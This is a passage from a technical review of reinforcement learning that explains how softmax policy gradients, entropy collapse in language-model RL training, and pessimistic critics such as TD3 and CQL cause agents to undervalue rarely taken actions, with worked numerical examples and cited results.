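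Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, demonstrated the effect with two actions whose rewards are always 1 and 0. They used the natural gradient with a baseline of −1, so even the action with reward 0 gained probability whenever the agent took it. They did 100 runs at each of three step sizes, and the share that ended on the worse action rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

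Researchers usually choose baselines to reduce noise in the updates, but Chung and colleagues found that less noise doesn't always help. With three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, the baseline that minimizes noise can lie below 0.7. The second-best action then gains probability each time the agent takes it, and in some runs the agent never switches to the best one. A higher baseline made the updates noisier but always led to the best action. Chung and colleagues also compared pairs of baselines equally far above and below the minimum-noise one, which produce equally noisy updates. The lower baseline made learners commit early, sometimes to the wrong action, while the higher one kept them changing their choices for longer.

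A common baseline is the policy's current average reward. In *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023), Mei, Chung and colleagues proved that the natural gradient with this baseline reaches the best action with certainty. The updates can still be arbitrarily noisy, so the baseline helps by making them less aggressive.

That result needs a special learning rate if rewards vary by chance. In the running example, at a probability of 1% and a baseline of about 0.5, a single loss on the risky action changes its score by 0.05 × (−1.5)/0.01 = −7.5. This divides its odds by about 1,800, nearly eliminating the better action after one unlucky draw. The theorem's learning rate avoids this because it is proportional to the probability of the action taken, which cancels the division by that probability. The required rate also depends on the action's true advantage, which a real learner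 would have to estimate.

### Certain recovery and very long waits

For the ordinary softmax gradient, recovery is certain in simple problems. *Small steps no more* (Mei, Dai, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a single situation with bounded rewards and no two actions of equal value, the probability of the best action goes to 1 with any constant learning rate, however large. Because of the braking factor, the agent can't sample only one action forever, so it samples at least two actions infinitely often. The best action must be among them. Otherwise, the worst of them would keep losing score while the best action's score stayed bounded, and the agent would have to return to the best action.

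Their simulations show that this guarantees little within a given run. They used four actions with mean rewards of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4, and ran the learner ten times at each of four learning rates, for a million steps each time. At rates of 1 and 10, every run converged. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still far from the best policy at the end, and at 1,000, three were.

Problems with many situations can take far longer, even without any noise. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a chain of situations with at most three actions each. They gave the learner exact gradients and a uniform starting policy, so neither bad luck nor a bad start can explain the delay. Up to constant factors, the time to learn the right action at each main link of the chain is at least the time needed two links earlier, raised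 to the power 1.5. If the first links take 10,000 steps, later ones take at least on the order of a million, then a billion, then 30 trillion. The number of steps grows at least as

(1/α) × S^(2^(c/(1 − γ)))

where S is the number of situations, γ is the discount and *c* is a constant. The exponent is itself exponential in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. This is a worst case that Li and colleagues designed to be hard, and it doesn't mean that typical tasks behave this way. It does rule out any general promise that exact gradients and an even start will keep the wait short.

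Randomness can keep a learner away from an action for a long time even when there is only one situation. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers one best action, a second that is worse by a small gap Δ, and many others that are worse by 1. The poor actions quickly lose probability to the two good ones. But whichever of the two is slightly ahead gets tried more often, so its score rises faster and its lead grows. The learner in effect settles on one before it has enough evidence to tell which is better.

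Lattimore's approximation of this early phase also shows how small the learning rate must be. The best action's lead from its higher value is proportional to 2Δ, and the typical lead due to chance is proportional to √α. Both grow by about the same factor, so the probability that the wrong action comes out ahead depends on the ratio 2Δ/√α. With a gap Δ of 0.1 and a learning rate α of 0.01, the ratio is 2, and the wrong action would come out ahead about 2% of the time. This rises to 26% at a learning rate of 0.1 and 42% at a rate of 1.

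Lattimore proved that in such problems the expected loss grows linearly with the length of the run unless the learning rate is on the order of Δ² or smaller. The proof works in continuous time and requires the number of actions to grow with the logarithm of the run's length. In his simulations with only three actions, the effect largely disappeared.

The two-action case is much easier, and a learning rate just below the gap itself is enough. In the running example, with a learning rate of 0.05, 10,000 steps and equal starting probabilities, Lattimore's bound on the expected loss is about 70 units of reward. An agent that always took the safe action would lose 1,000.

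For more actions, Lattimore's guarantee requires a learning rate of at most Δ²/(8 ln(2n²)), where *n* is the number of steps. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) extends the guarantee to ordinary step-by-step learning under a similar condition. It also cites a result by Baudry and colleagues that, if all the worse actions are equally bad, a rate proportional to the gap divided by the number of actions is small enough.

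Small steps slow an agent's return to an action it has already turned away from. With a gap of 0.1 and a million steps, the first of these conditions allows a learning rate of about 0.00004. At that rate, the 541 units needed to recover from 1% take about 12 million steps. The learning rate that best protects a new learner from settling on the wrong action would therefore leave an agent stuck for the entire run if the environment changed later. An entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for keeping its probabilities spread out, can stop any of them from falling so low, but it also changes the policy the agent finally learns.

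These long waits are consistent with the guarantee of eventual recovery, which applies to a fixed problem with unlimited time. Lattimore starts with a run of a given length and constructs a problem on which the wait is longer than the run, using more actions for longer runs. He points out that the learner does eventually find the best action if the run continues on the same problem. Li and colleagues' waiting times are also enormous but finite. In the two-action formula, the wait is finite for every starting probability above zero, but a low enough starting probability makes it longer than any given run.

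AI alignment researcher Alex Turner is more skeptical of convergence theorems in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner argues that they don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. *Small steps no more* proves that the learner keeps sampling the best action, rather than assuming it, but the proof covers a single situation in which no action is fatal. Turner mainly claims that reward strengthens the computations that led the agent to act as it did, and doesn't become the agent's goal. For example, a robot that earns reward for putting away trash gets better at recognizing trash and picking it up. Turner limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the environment. On this account, a high reward that the agent never receives because it avoids the action can't strengthen anything,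 which fits the factor π(a) in the score equation. But updates also change the scores of actions the agent didn't take. In the running example, the loss on the risky action raised the score of the safe one. In November 2022 Turner withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, and the essay now describes reward as making certain actions more likely in certain situations.

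## Tracking the loss of randomness in language-model training

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, the text so far is the situation and the next token is the action. The model is a softmax policy, so an avoided token can take as long to return as any other avoided action. But the model chooses from a vocabulary of often more than 100,000 tokens and faces a new situation after each one. Developers can't follow all these probabilities, so they usually watch the entropy. For a single choice of token it is

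H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token *v* and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero if one token has all the probability and highest if all tokens are equally likely. Suppose the safe, bad and risky actions of the last section were tokens with probabilities of 94%, 5% and 1%. With natural logarithms, the entropy would be 0.254, which is as much variety as an even choice among about 1.3 tokens.

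Entropy often falls quickly during training. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Its average entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero.

They used GRPO, which scores each answer against a group of answers to the same prompt. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every token then gets its answer's advantage,

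A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If seven of eight answers are right, each right answer gets about +0.38 and the wrong one gets −2.65. If the wrong answer was the only one that used an unusual approach, and it was wrong only because of a slip in the last line, the tokens that began this approach still get a penalty seven times as large as the reward for the usual opening in each right answer. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the group.

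### When entropy falls

Small changes Δz in the tokens' scores change the entropy by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Σ p(v) [log p(v) + H] Δz(v)

The bracket is positive for tokens with a probability above e^(−H), which is 78% in the example, and negative for the rest. Raising a token's score therefore lowers entropy if the token is likely and increases it if the token is unlikely. The sum is the covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and their score changes.

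As in the last section, the policy gradient changes a token's score by α × p(v) × A(v) on average. Substituting this gives

ΔH ≈ −α Σ p(v)² A(v) [log p(v) + H]

*Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for language models: entropy falls when probability and advantage are positively correlated, meaning that the tokens the model already favors also tend to earn more reward. A model that starts out good at a task will therefore lose entropy even under purely on-policy training.

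In the three-token example, the rule implies that entropy falls by 0.0148α per step. The safe token's rise in probability accounts for 0.0083α of this, and the bad token's decline for 0.0065α. The risky token has the largest advantage, but its rise offsets less than 0.0001α because the formula weights each token by its squared probability. Nearly half of the fall comes from the bad token, which should lose probability, so falling entropy isn't by itself a sign of undervaluation.

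Single updates can push entropy either way. The table shows the entropy after one update from 0.254, with a step size of 0.5.

| Token the model drew | Advantage of +1 | Advantage of −1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe (94%) | 0.245 | 0.263 |
| Risky (1%) | 0.381 | 0.170 |

Rewarding a likely token makes the policy less random, and penalizing it does the opposite. For an unlikely token, the effects are reversed and much larger, but the model draws the likely token 94 times as often. If advantages did not depend on which token the model drew, small updates would cancel out on average.

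Tang, Zhan and colleagues tested the four cases on real models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). They multiplied the advantages of the most or least probable 20% of tokens, in right or wrong answers, by 5 or 0.2. Entropy moved in the expected direction in all four.

### The squeeze effect

Penalizing an unlikely token narrows the policy because the update raises the score of every other token in proportion to that token's own probability, so the most likely token gains the most. In the example, a penalty on the risky token raises the safe token's score by 0.47 and the bad token's by only 0.025. The risky token's probability drops from 1% to 0.39%, and the safe token's rises from 94% to 96.3%. The bad token's probability falls from 5% to 3.3%, even though the model didn't draw it and its score rose, because the safe token's score rose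 far more.

Ren and Sutherland named this the squeeze effect. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) shows that the most likely token's score rises the most whenever a different token is penalized. A good but rare token can therefore lose probability without being penalized. If the model draws the bad token and gets the same penalty, the risky token's probability falls from 1% to 0.65%.

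Rare tokens then appear in fewer answers. Peng and colleagues give the expected number of different tokens among K independent draws as

Σ [1 − (1 − p(v))^K]

Each term is the chance that a given token appears at least once. In a group of eight answers, one penalty cuts this chance for the risky token from 7.7% to 3.1%.

In *Anchored Policy Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call the resulting loss of alternatives irreversible. A softmax policy can in principle recover them, because its probabilities never reach zero, but the loss can last for the whole of a real training run. To estimate what a model could lose, they gave one the correct solutions to 1,000 mathematics problems, token by token. The next token was the model's top choice in 83.84% of cases and among its top eight in 97.47%. They conclude that a model reduced to its top choice at each step would lose about 16% of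 valid steps. The true loss is probably smaller, since a different token can begin an equally valid step.

The squeeze effect can suppress particular rare tokens, but it doesn't seem to be the main cause of the overall fall in entropy. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one model only on rewarded tokens and another only on penalized ones. Entropy was 0.015 with only rewarded tokens and 0.88 with only penalized tokens, compared with 0.018 in ordinary GRPO, which uses both. They explain that a model mostly samples high-probability tokens, so most penalties fall on those tokens and shift probability to others.

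Training on penalties alone isn't a remedy, though. When Tang and colleagues tried it on one model, probability kept moving to irrelevant tokens until the output became garbled.

### How well the rule predicts entropy

Two tests of the rule seem to contradict each other. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, compared predicted with measured entropy changes during ordinary GRPO training. The first estimate they tried, an earlier covariance estimate by Cui and colleagues, had a rank correlation with the measurements of only 0.04 to 0.08 on three models (1 is perfect agreement in order, 0 is none). But Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, found that a covariance formula gave the right direction in 42 of 44 cases, with a rank correlation of 0.986.

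The difference is that Yu and colleagues used measured score changes in the formula. They saved each model at several points in training and compared its scores across the whole vocabulary from one saved version to the next. When the score changes are known, the first formula above is close to plain calculus and holds regardless of what caused them. Their result therefore shows that the approximation stays accurate even over long stretches of training, but not that advantages determine how the scores change.

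An estimate based on advantages also has to predict the score changes. This is harder in a neural network, where training on one token also shifts the scores of others. According to Hao and colleagues, the estimate by Cui and colleagues also assumes that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch, which is rarely true. Hao and colleagues' formula starts from advantages too, but they compute it token by token and account for clipping, which limits updates. Its rank correlations were 0.61 to 0.72.

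The rule is therefore sound, but advantages alone predict entropy only roughly. When versions of the model can be saved, it is better to measure the probabilities directly.

### Changing the clipping

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of answers. To keep the policy from moving too far, clipping drops a rewarded token from the update once its probability has risen by a set fraction, usually 20%, and a penalized token once its probability has fallen by that fraction. The upper limit mostly restricts rare tokens that were rewarded, because a token at 1% can rise to only about 1.2% per batch, while a token at 94% can never reach its limit of 112.8%.

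DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 28% and keeps the lower limit at 20%. Jin and colleagues tested this change with four updates per batch. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@64 is the share of problems for which at least one of 64 answers is right.

| Clipping limits | Entropy | Accuracy per answer | Pass@64 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% up, 20% down | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
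| 28% up, 20% down | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| 20% up, 28% down | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |

With the higher upper limit, the model kept far more variety and solved more problems over many attempts, but its accuracy per answer was one point lower. The looser lower limit let the probabilities of penalized rare tokens fall further, and both accuracy measures got worse.

Rounding can undo the benefit without anyone noticing. Petrenko and colleagues found that common training software rounds log-probabilities to a 16-bit format before it computes the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. For a token at 1%, the rounding can distort this ratio by up to about 3%. The errors make the ratio too high on average, so rewarded tokens reach the upper limit too early and penalized ones reach the lower limit too late. This effect is the opposite of that of DAPO's change. Computing the log-probabilities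 and the ratio in full precision fixes the problem.

Changing the clipping rule can't help if the model makes only one update per batch, because no probability has moved before that update. Entropy collapsed in much the same way when Xu and colleagues trained with one update per batch. They instead multiply the updates that raise entropy by 1 + λ and those that lower it by 1 − λ, choosing λ so that the estimated total change in entropy is zero. If the decreases add up to three times the increases, λ is 0.5.

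### Shielding plausible tokens

Clipping treats all rare tokens alike, though most of a large vocabulary is useless at any given point. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore examined which rare tokens disappear. Under GRPO, words such as "wait", "however" and "perhaps", which often open a new line of reasoning, stopped appearing as low-probability choices. An entropy bonus didn't prevent this and mostly brought in words that made no sense in context. Performance collapsed even sooner than without it.

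Their method, Lp-Reg, tries to separate the two kinds of rare token by probability. It first filters out every token less than 2% as likely as the most likely one, then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, which gives a reference distribution. It penalizes departures from this reference only when a token in a wrong answer passed the filter but is among the least likely 1% of sampled tokens in the batch (0.5% for the larger model). The penalty grows steeply as the probability of any token that passed the filter approaches zero.

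A 14-billion-parameter model trained with Lp-Reg reached an average of 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, 2.66 points above earlier methods. A 32-billion-parameter model trained stably for 3,000 steps, which took 81,204 hours of processor time. Lp-Reg also removes the lower clipping limit and greatly loosens the upper one, so the gain over ordinary GRPO doesn't come from the shield alone.

In the three-token example, Lp-Reg would protect the wrong token. The cutoff is 2% of 94%, or 1.88%, so the filter discards the risky token and keeps the bad one. The method uses a token's current probability as a stand-in for its worth. It can keep a plausible token from becoming very rare, but it doesn't restore one that already is.

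Peng and colleagues propose CaSP, a method that works on both right and wrong answers. In right answers, it gives a small part of each token's reward to the model's few most likely candidates. In wrong answers, it increases a token's penalty only if that token was the most likely candidate, since penalizing other tokens would trigger the squeeze effect. Both changes apply only where the model is relatively uncertain. When they applied CaSP to every token, accuracy per answer fell by 9.3 points.

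They illustrate it with a small tree in which an agent chooses one of four letters three times. Six of the 64 possible sequences earn a reward. Ordinary GRPO ended up producing only one of the six. Because that sequence is correct, the loss of the other five did not show up in the reward. GRPO with an entropy bonus found all six but also kept taking dead ends, and only 48% of its 1,000 sampled answers were correct. CaSP kept all six with an accuracy of 100%.

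The differences are smaller on real problems. The next table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Accuracy per answer | Pass@256 |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 25.8% | 76.4% |
| GRPO | 41.7% | 76.1% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 39.8% | 78.1% |
| CaSP | 43.4% | 80.5% |

With a 32-billion-parameter model, the entropy bonus lowered both measures relative to GRPO, while CaSP raised both. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that CaSP can't directly recover a useful token that has dropped out of the top candidates, a limit similar to Lp-Reg's.

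### When an entropy bonus is enough

An entropy bonus adds τ × H to the reward, where τ sets its strength. In a single situation, the best policy under this new objective gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(mean reward / τ)

When the agent has only the safe and risky actions and τ = 0.1, it ends up choosing the risky one 73% of the time. It earns about 0.027 less reward per choice than if it always took the risky action. But an agent that starts out choosing the risky action 1% of the time needs about 132 units of time to reach 50%, instead of the 541 in the last section. This is worthwhile if the agent has few actions and might have misjudged one of them.

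With a large vocabulary, a bonus that works at one strength can mostly add noise at twice that strength. If there are also 100,000 useless tokens, each worth −0.5 like the bad action, each gets very little probability, but together they get 55% at τ = 0.1. Halving τ to 0.05 reduces their combined share to about 0.002% and raises the risky action's share to 88%.

This sensitivity is one reason developers adjust the bonus during training. Jin and colleagues turned it on only when entropy fell below its level before training, and kept strengthening it while entropy stayed there. Accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks was 45.4%, compared with 45.0% for GRPO, and pass@64 was 73.8%, compared with 71.3%. But on a programming benchmark that the training data didn't cover, accuracy per answer was 6.3%, compared with 12.4% for GRPO.

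Whether it is better to raise or lower entropy also depends on the task. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that an entropy bonus worked better on datasets with a high average number of distinct correct solutions per problem, and an entropy penalty worked better where that average was low. When a problem has only one good solution method, extra variety mainly produces errors.

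A bonus that works at first may also stop working. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports that an entropy bonus and a novelty bonus reached the same peak pass@32, 28.0%, in small-scale runs on hard olympiad problems. The entropy-bonus run peaked at step 5 and then got worse, while the novelty-bonus run stayed stable through step 20.

An entropy bonus is therefore a reasonable first choice when the agent has either few actions or many good solutions, and someone tests accuracy regularly. When the vocabulary is large and few continuations are good, protecting only plausible tokens is safer.

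### What to log and when to roll back

Developers should log entropy throughout training, because its final value alone omits much of the relevant information. Petrenko and colleagues found that a model's cumulative entropy over a run was positively correlated with its test accuracy. Runs that differed only in the last steps performed about equally well.

But entropy alone is a poor guide. Yu and colleagues compared six training methods and found no consistent link between entropy and accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero within the first quarter of training. The smaller of the two models trained with it solved 61.0% of problems in a standard test on the first try, close to GRPO's 63.8%. The damage appeared only over repeated attempts, where its pass@64 (the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries) was 85.6%, against GRPO's 93.0%. Models also tended to be less certain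 in wrong answers than in right ones, so high average entropy may partly reflect confusion.

The probabilities of lower-ranked tokens show the loss of randomness more directly. Peng and colleagues record the average log-probability of the model's most likely token, second most likely token and so on, along with that of the token it drew. Under GRPO, the drawn token's average moves toward that of the most likely token, which means that the model draws its most likely token more and more often. To check a particular avoided action, a developer should also log that action's probability on a fixed set of prompts, because a token's probability can fall from 1% to 0.01% at one important point without visibly changing an average over thousands of others.

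Variety in wording can also hide a lack of variety in ideas. *REI* (2026), which trains models to propose research ideas, sorted every response into one of five categories. Token entropy fell similarly under all training methods, but under the baseline methods one category grew steadily while the others shrank. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measured the effective number of different answers per prompt, which fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 during training. On one set of school mathematics problems, it ended at 1.3.

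A developer can compute such a number by grouping correct answers by solution method, taking the entropy of the groups' shares and raising *e* to that power. The result is 6 for a model that uses six methods equally often and 1 for a model that always uses the same method. Yu and colleagues found that models which kept more methods also tended to have a higher pass@64, though they compared only five or six trained models of each size.

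If these measures show a collapse, the developer can return to an earlier saved version, or checkpoint. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, give a rule for this from their work on agents that do research on the web. They average entropy H and answer correctness *a* over a window of *w* updates and look for

H(u − w) − H(u) ≥ δ_H  and  |a(u) − a(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

where *u* is the current update and the two δs are thresholds. A rollback follows if both conditions hold for several checks in a row. The second condition matters because entropy should fall while a model is improving. They use the correctness score alone, without the bonuses and penalties for behavior that also enter the reward, since changes in those could mask a plateau.

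In the *Long-MDR* run, the researchers restored both the model and the optimizer's internal state from before the collapse. They then set the strength of the entropy bonus to 0.005 and lowered the learning rate from 0.000002 to 0.0000015. Entropy recovered, and the resumed run did better in validation than the original. This was a single run with two changes made at once, so it doesn't show which change helped. Under this rule, the only way to tell a collapsed model from one that has learned all it can is to see whether the resumed run improves.

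In the two-action example, suppose the action's probability has fallen to 0.1%. Returning to a checkpoint where it was still 1% would shorten the time it takes to reach 50% from 5,064 units to 541. However, the agent would lose whatever else it had learned since that checkpoint. And if a penalty had already made the action rare before the first checkpoint was saved, there would be no better checkpoint to return to.

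## Checking whether the value estimates are pessimistic by design

The low estimates described so far came from bad luck, a changed environment or penalties attributed to the wrong action. A pessimistic algorithm also lowers estimates by design where data are scarce, as they nearly always are for an avoided action. Before treating a low estimate as evidence about the action, an observer should check which algorithm produced it and how much that algorithm subtracts.

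### Why designers lower estimates

An agent that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0.5, and the errors in their estimates average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest estimate will be about 0.96 on average. Most value-learning methods also bootstrap, meaning they use one estimate to update another, so the inflated number feeds into the estimates for earlier situations. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that, under some basic assumptions, actor–critic agents have the same problem, even though the actor only moves gradually toward actions with higher estimates.

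An agent that is still acting can expose an overestimate by taking the action and seeing what happens. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and has no such chance. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, derived a bound on what an agent loses by choosing the option with the highest estimate:

loss ≤ min over x of [best value − estimate of x] + max over x of [estimate of x − value of x]

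The first term is small if at least one option has an estimate close to the best value, but the second is small only if no option has a large overestimate.

An overestimate can do more harm than a larger underestimate. In the running example, the risky action is worth 0.6, the safe one 0.5 and the bad one −0.5. If the agent's only error is to estimate the risky action at −1, an underestimate of 1.6, it picks the safe action and loses 0.1 per choice. If it also estimates the bad action at 0.7, an overestimate of 1.2, it picks that one and loses 1.1, eleven times as much. Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks resemble this case, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and a dataset leaves the values of most of them uncertain. Some bad policy will then usually have an estimate that is too high.

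### The lower of two critics

TD3, the algorithm that Fujimoto and colleagues introduced, trains two critics and updates both toward a target based on the lower of their estimates:

target = reward + γ × min(Q₁, Q₂)

Q₁ and Q₂ are the two critics' value estimates for the next situation and the action the actor would take there. Soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, also uses the lower of the two estimates. The design is still in use, for example in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on TD3.

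Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that taking the minimum of two value estimates can cause underestimates. They consider these far preferable to overestimates because the policy avoids actions with low estimates and so doesn't spread the error. This is a good argument about the agent's other estimates, but avoiding an action also makes the underestimate of that action last.

The lower of two numbers equals their average minus half the gap between them. For example, if two critics estimate the risky action's value at 0.9 and 0.3, their average matches the true value of 0.6, but the lower estimate is 0.3. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the lower estimate is too low by 0.56σ on average. A σ above about 0.18 is therefore enough to bring the risky action's average lower estimate below 0.5, the value of the safe action. Errors tend to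 be larger for actions the agent rarely takes, so using the lower estimate tends to undervalue those actions most.

A developer can check for this by logging both critics separately. If their average for the avoided action is above the estimate for the preferred action but the lower of the two is below it, taking the minimum makes the avoided action look worse. If both critics give the same low number, something else is the cause. The effect also depends on where the algorithm uses the minimum. TD3 uses it only in the target, where it lowers the value of whatever follows an action, and the actor maximizes the first critic's estimate alone. In SAC, the actor maximizes the lower estimate.

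The usual test for biased critics can't detect an error in the value of an avoided action, because it compares the critic's estimates with returns from the current policy, which doesn't take that action. Fujimoto and colleagues used this test on DDPG, TD3's predecessor. They compared the average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes of the current policy and found clear overestimates.

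Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, named the resulting failure "pessimistic underexploration". They consider agents with continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, which the actor draws from a bell curve around a preferred action. If the lower estimate peaks at an action that isn't the best, the actor moves its bell curve to that peak and narrows it. It then rarely samples the more distant actions that would show the peak to be false. SAC's entropy bonus keeps the curve from narrowing to nothing, but it doesn't make the agent explore more around a false peak. They plotted the critic for six randomly chosen situations from SAC training on a simulated four-legged robot and pointed to one that shows the effect. This confirms that the effect occurs but doesn't establish how often.

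Their remedy, optimistic actor–critic, keeps the lower estimate for training and uses an upper one to decide what to try:

upper estimate = average of the critics + k × half the gap between them

With k = 1, the upper estimate is the higher of the two critics' estimates. Ciosek and colleagues tuned k to 4.66, which gives the risky action in the example above an upper estimate of about 2.0. The agent shifts the center of its bell curve in the direction that raises the upper estimate, up to a fixed statistical distance from the original curve. The upper estimate can't directly inflate the critics' estimates because it affects only which data the agent collects.

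On Humanoid, the hardest of the five simulated robot tasks, the method reached a return of 5,033 (±147), compared with 4,586 (±117) for SAC. On the other tasks, the gains were smaller, absent or too noisy to judge. Using the lower estimate for the shift as well reduced performance on Humanoid but changed it little or not at all on the others.

The method has two limits for someone trying to get an agent to retry a particular avoided action. First, if both critics learned −1 from the same unlucky try, the gap between them is zero, so the upper estimate is also −1. Second, for a one-dimensional action, the permitted shift is a fixed number of standard deviations of the current curve (6.86 in one tuned version), so when the curve is very narrow, the shift may not reach a distant action. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) describes a later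 method, USAC, that lets the designer choose the degree of pessimism or optimism separately for the actor and the critic.

### Conservative Q-learning

Taking the lowest estimate from several critics doesn't control overestimates well enough when the dataset is fixed. In *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) compared predicted and true returns on three datasets for a simulated hopping robot. Even the lowest estimate from 20 critics overestimated the return by about 2,500 to 885,000. Their own method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), underestimated it by 7 to 43.

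CQL adds a term to the critic's training objective that lowers some estimates and raises others. For a single situation, the critic minimizes

α × [Σ μ(a)Q(a) − Σ β(a)Q(a)] + ½ Σ β(a) × (Q(a) − y(a))²

Q(a) is the estimate and y(a) is the ordinary target, which in the running example is the average logged reward. β(a) is the action's share of the data, and μ(a) is its probability under the policy whose action values CQL pushes down. The weight α sets how strongly CQL pushes them down and is not the learning rate from earlier sections.

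If the critic stores a separate number for each action, the minimum is easy to find. Setting the derivative with respect to Q(a) to zero gives

α × (μ(a) − β(a)) + β(a) × (Q(a) − y(a)) = 0

and therefore

Q(a) = y(a) − α × (μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

The data pull an estimate toward its target in proportion to β, while the downward push is proportional to μ. A rare action's estimate therefore moves far from its target. With α = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the estimate for an action that makes up 1% of the data falls by 0.1 × (50 − 1) = 4.9, while the estimate for an action that makes up the other 99% rises by about 0.05.

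If these are the risky and the safe action, and the log is long enough that both averages are exact, CQL estimates the value of the safe action as 0.55 and that of the risky one as 0.6 − 4.9 = −4.3, although no reward in the problem is below −1.

A common version of CQL sets μ to the softmax of the current estimates instead of keeping it fixed, so the downward push on an estimate weakens as the estimate falls. The table gives the estimate of the risky action for fixed and softmax μ, with α = 0.1 and a correct average of 0.6 in the log.

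| Risky action's share of the log | Estimate with μ fixed at 0.5 | Estimate with softmax μ |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 1% | −4.3 | −1.04 |
| 0.1% | −49.3 | −2.81 |

In both versions, the risky action falls behind the safe one once its share drops below about 29%.

A log from an agent that already avoids the action is a bad starting point for CQL. The action is rare in the log because the agent stopped taking it, perhaps after one unlucky loss, and CQL lowers the action's estimated value because it is rare. If the newly trained agent then generates the next log, the action's share of the data may drop from 1% to 0.1%, and another round of CQL lowers the estimate further, even without any new bad results.

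A longer log doesn't by itself reduce the underestimate, because the formula depends on the action's share of the log, not its number of tries. In a log of a million choices, a 1% share means 10,000 tries, enough to estimate the average reward to within about 0.008, but with softmax μ the value estimate is still −1.04. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed to prevent overestimates shrinks as data accumulate, so a designer can reduce α as the log grows. To keep the risky action ahead at a 1% share, α would have to be below about 0.002.

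CQL raises the estimate for an action that the policy takes less often than it appears in the data, because μ/β is then below 1. The increase is at most α. Kumar and colleagues therefore prove only that, for a large enough α, the average estimate under the policy is no higher than the policy's true value. A simpler version without the raising term gives low estimates for every action, but its predictions for the hopping robot were 23 to 157 too low. Kumar and colleagues also prove that, with a large enough α, CQL widens the gap between its estimates for logged actions and its estimates for the actions it pushes down. A wide gap in a CQL critic is therefore poor evidence that the avoided action is much worse.

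Checking the critic's average over the log may not reveal the problem. In the one-situation example, the changes cancel when weighted by each action's share, because 1% of −4.9 and 99% of +0.05 add up to zero. An observer has to look at the avoided action separately. If the log contains enough tries of that action, averaging the returns that followed gives an estimate without the penalty. In a one-step problem, adding α × (μ/β − 1) back to the critic's value gives the same answer. This doesn't work in longer problems, because the target also contains penalties from later steps.

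### Worst-case learning

Heger's algorithm from the 1990s goes further and never raises an estimate. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the average can be a treacherous guide and proposed choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case cost. The algorithm, a counterpart to Q-learning, stores the highest cost ever seen for each action. In terms of rewards, as Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, writes it, the update is

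new estimate = min(old estimate, reward + γ × highest estimate in the next situation)

If the estimates start high enough, the risky action's estimate falls to −1 at the first loss and stays there, however many wins follow. An agent that tries the action ten times has an 89% chance of at least one loss. More exploration only makes the low estimate more likely, so the remedies for a frozen estimate don't work here.

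The estimate of −1 for the risky action is too low as an estimate of its average reward, but it is exact by Heger's criterion, which values an action by its worst outcome. That outcome is −1 for the risky action and 0.5 for the safe one. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that in a related worst-case method with known rewards, inaccurate estimates can only be too high, since the agent may not yet have seen the worst outcome.

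That defense holds only if the recorded penalty was real and still applies. If the risky action improves until it always wins, its worst case rises to +1 while the stored value remains −1. A penalty that belonged to an earlier step or came from a faulty sensor also stays in the estimate. In these cases the value is wrong even as a worst-case estimate, and someone has to reset it by hand.

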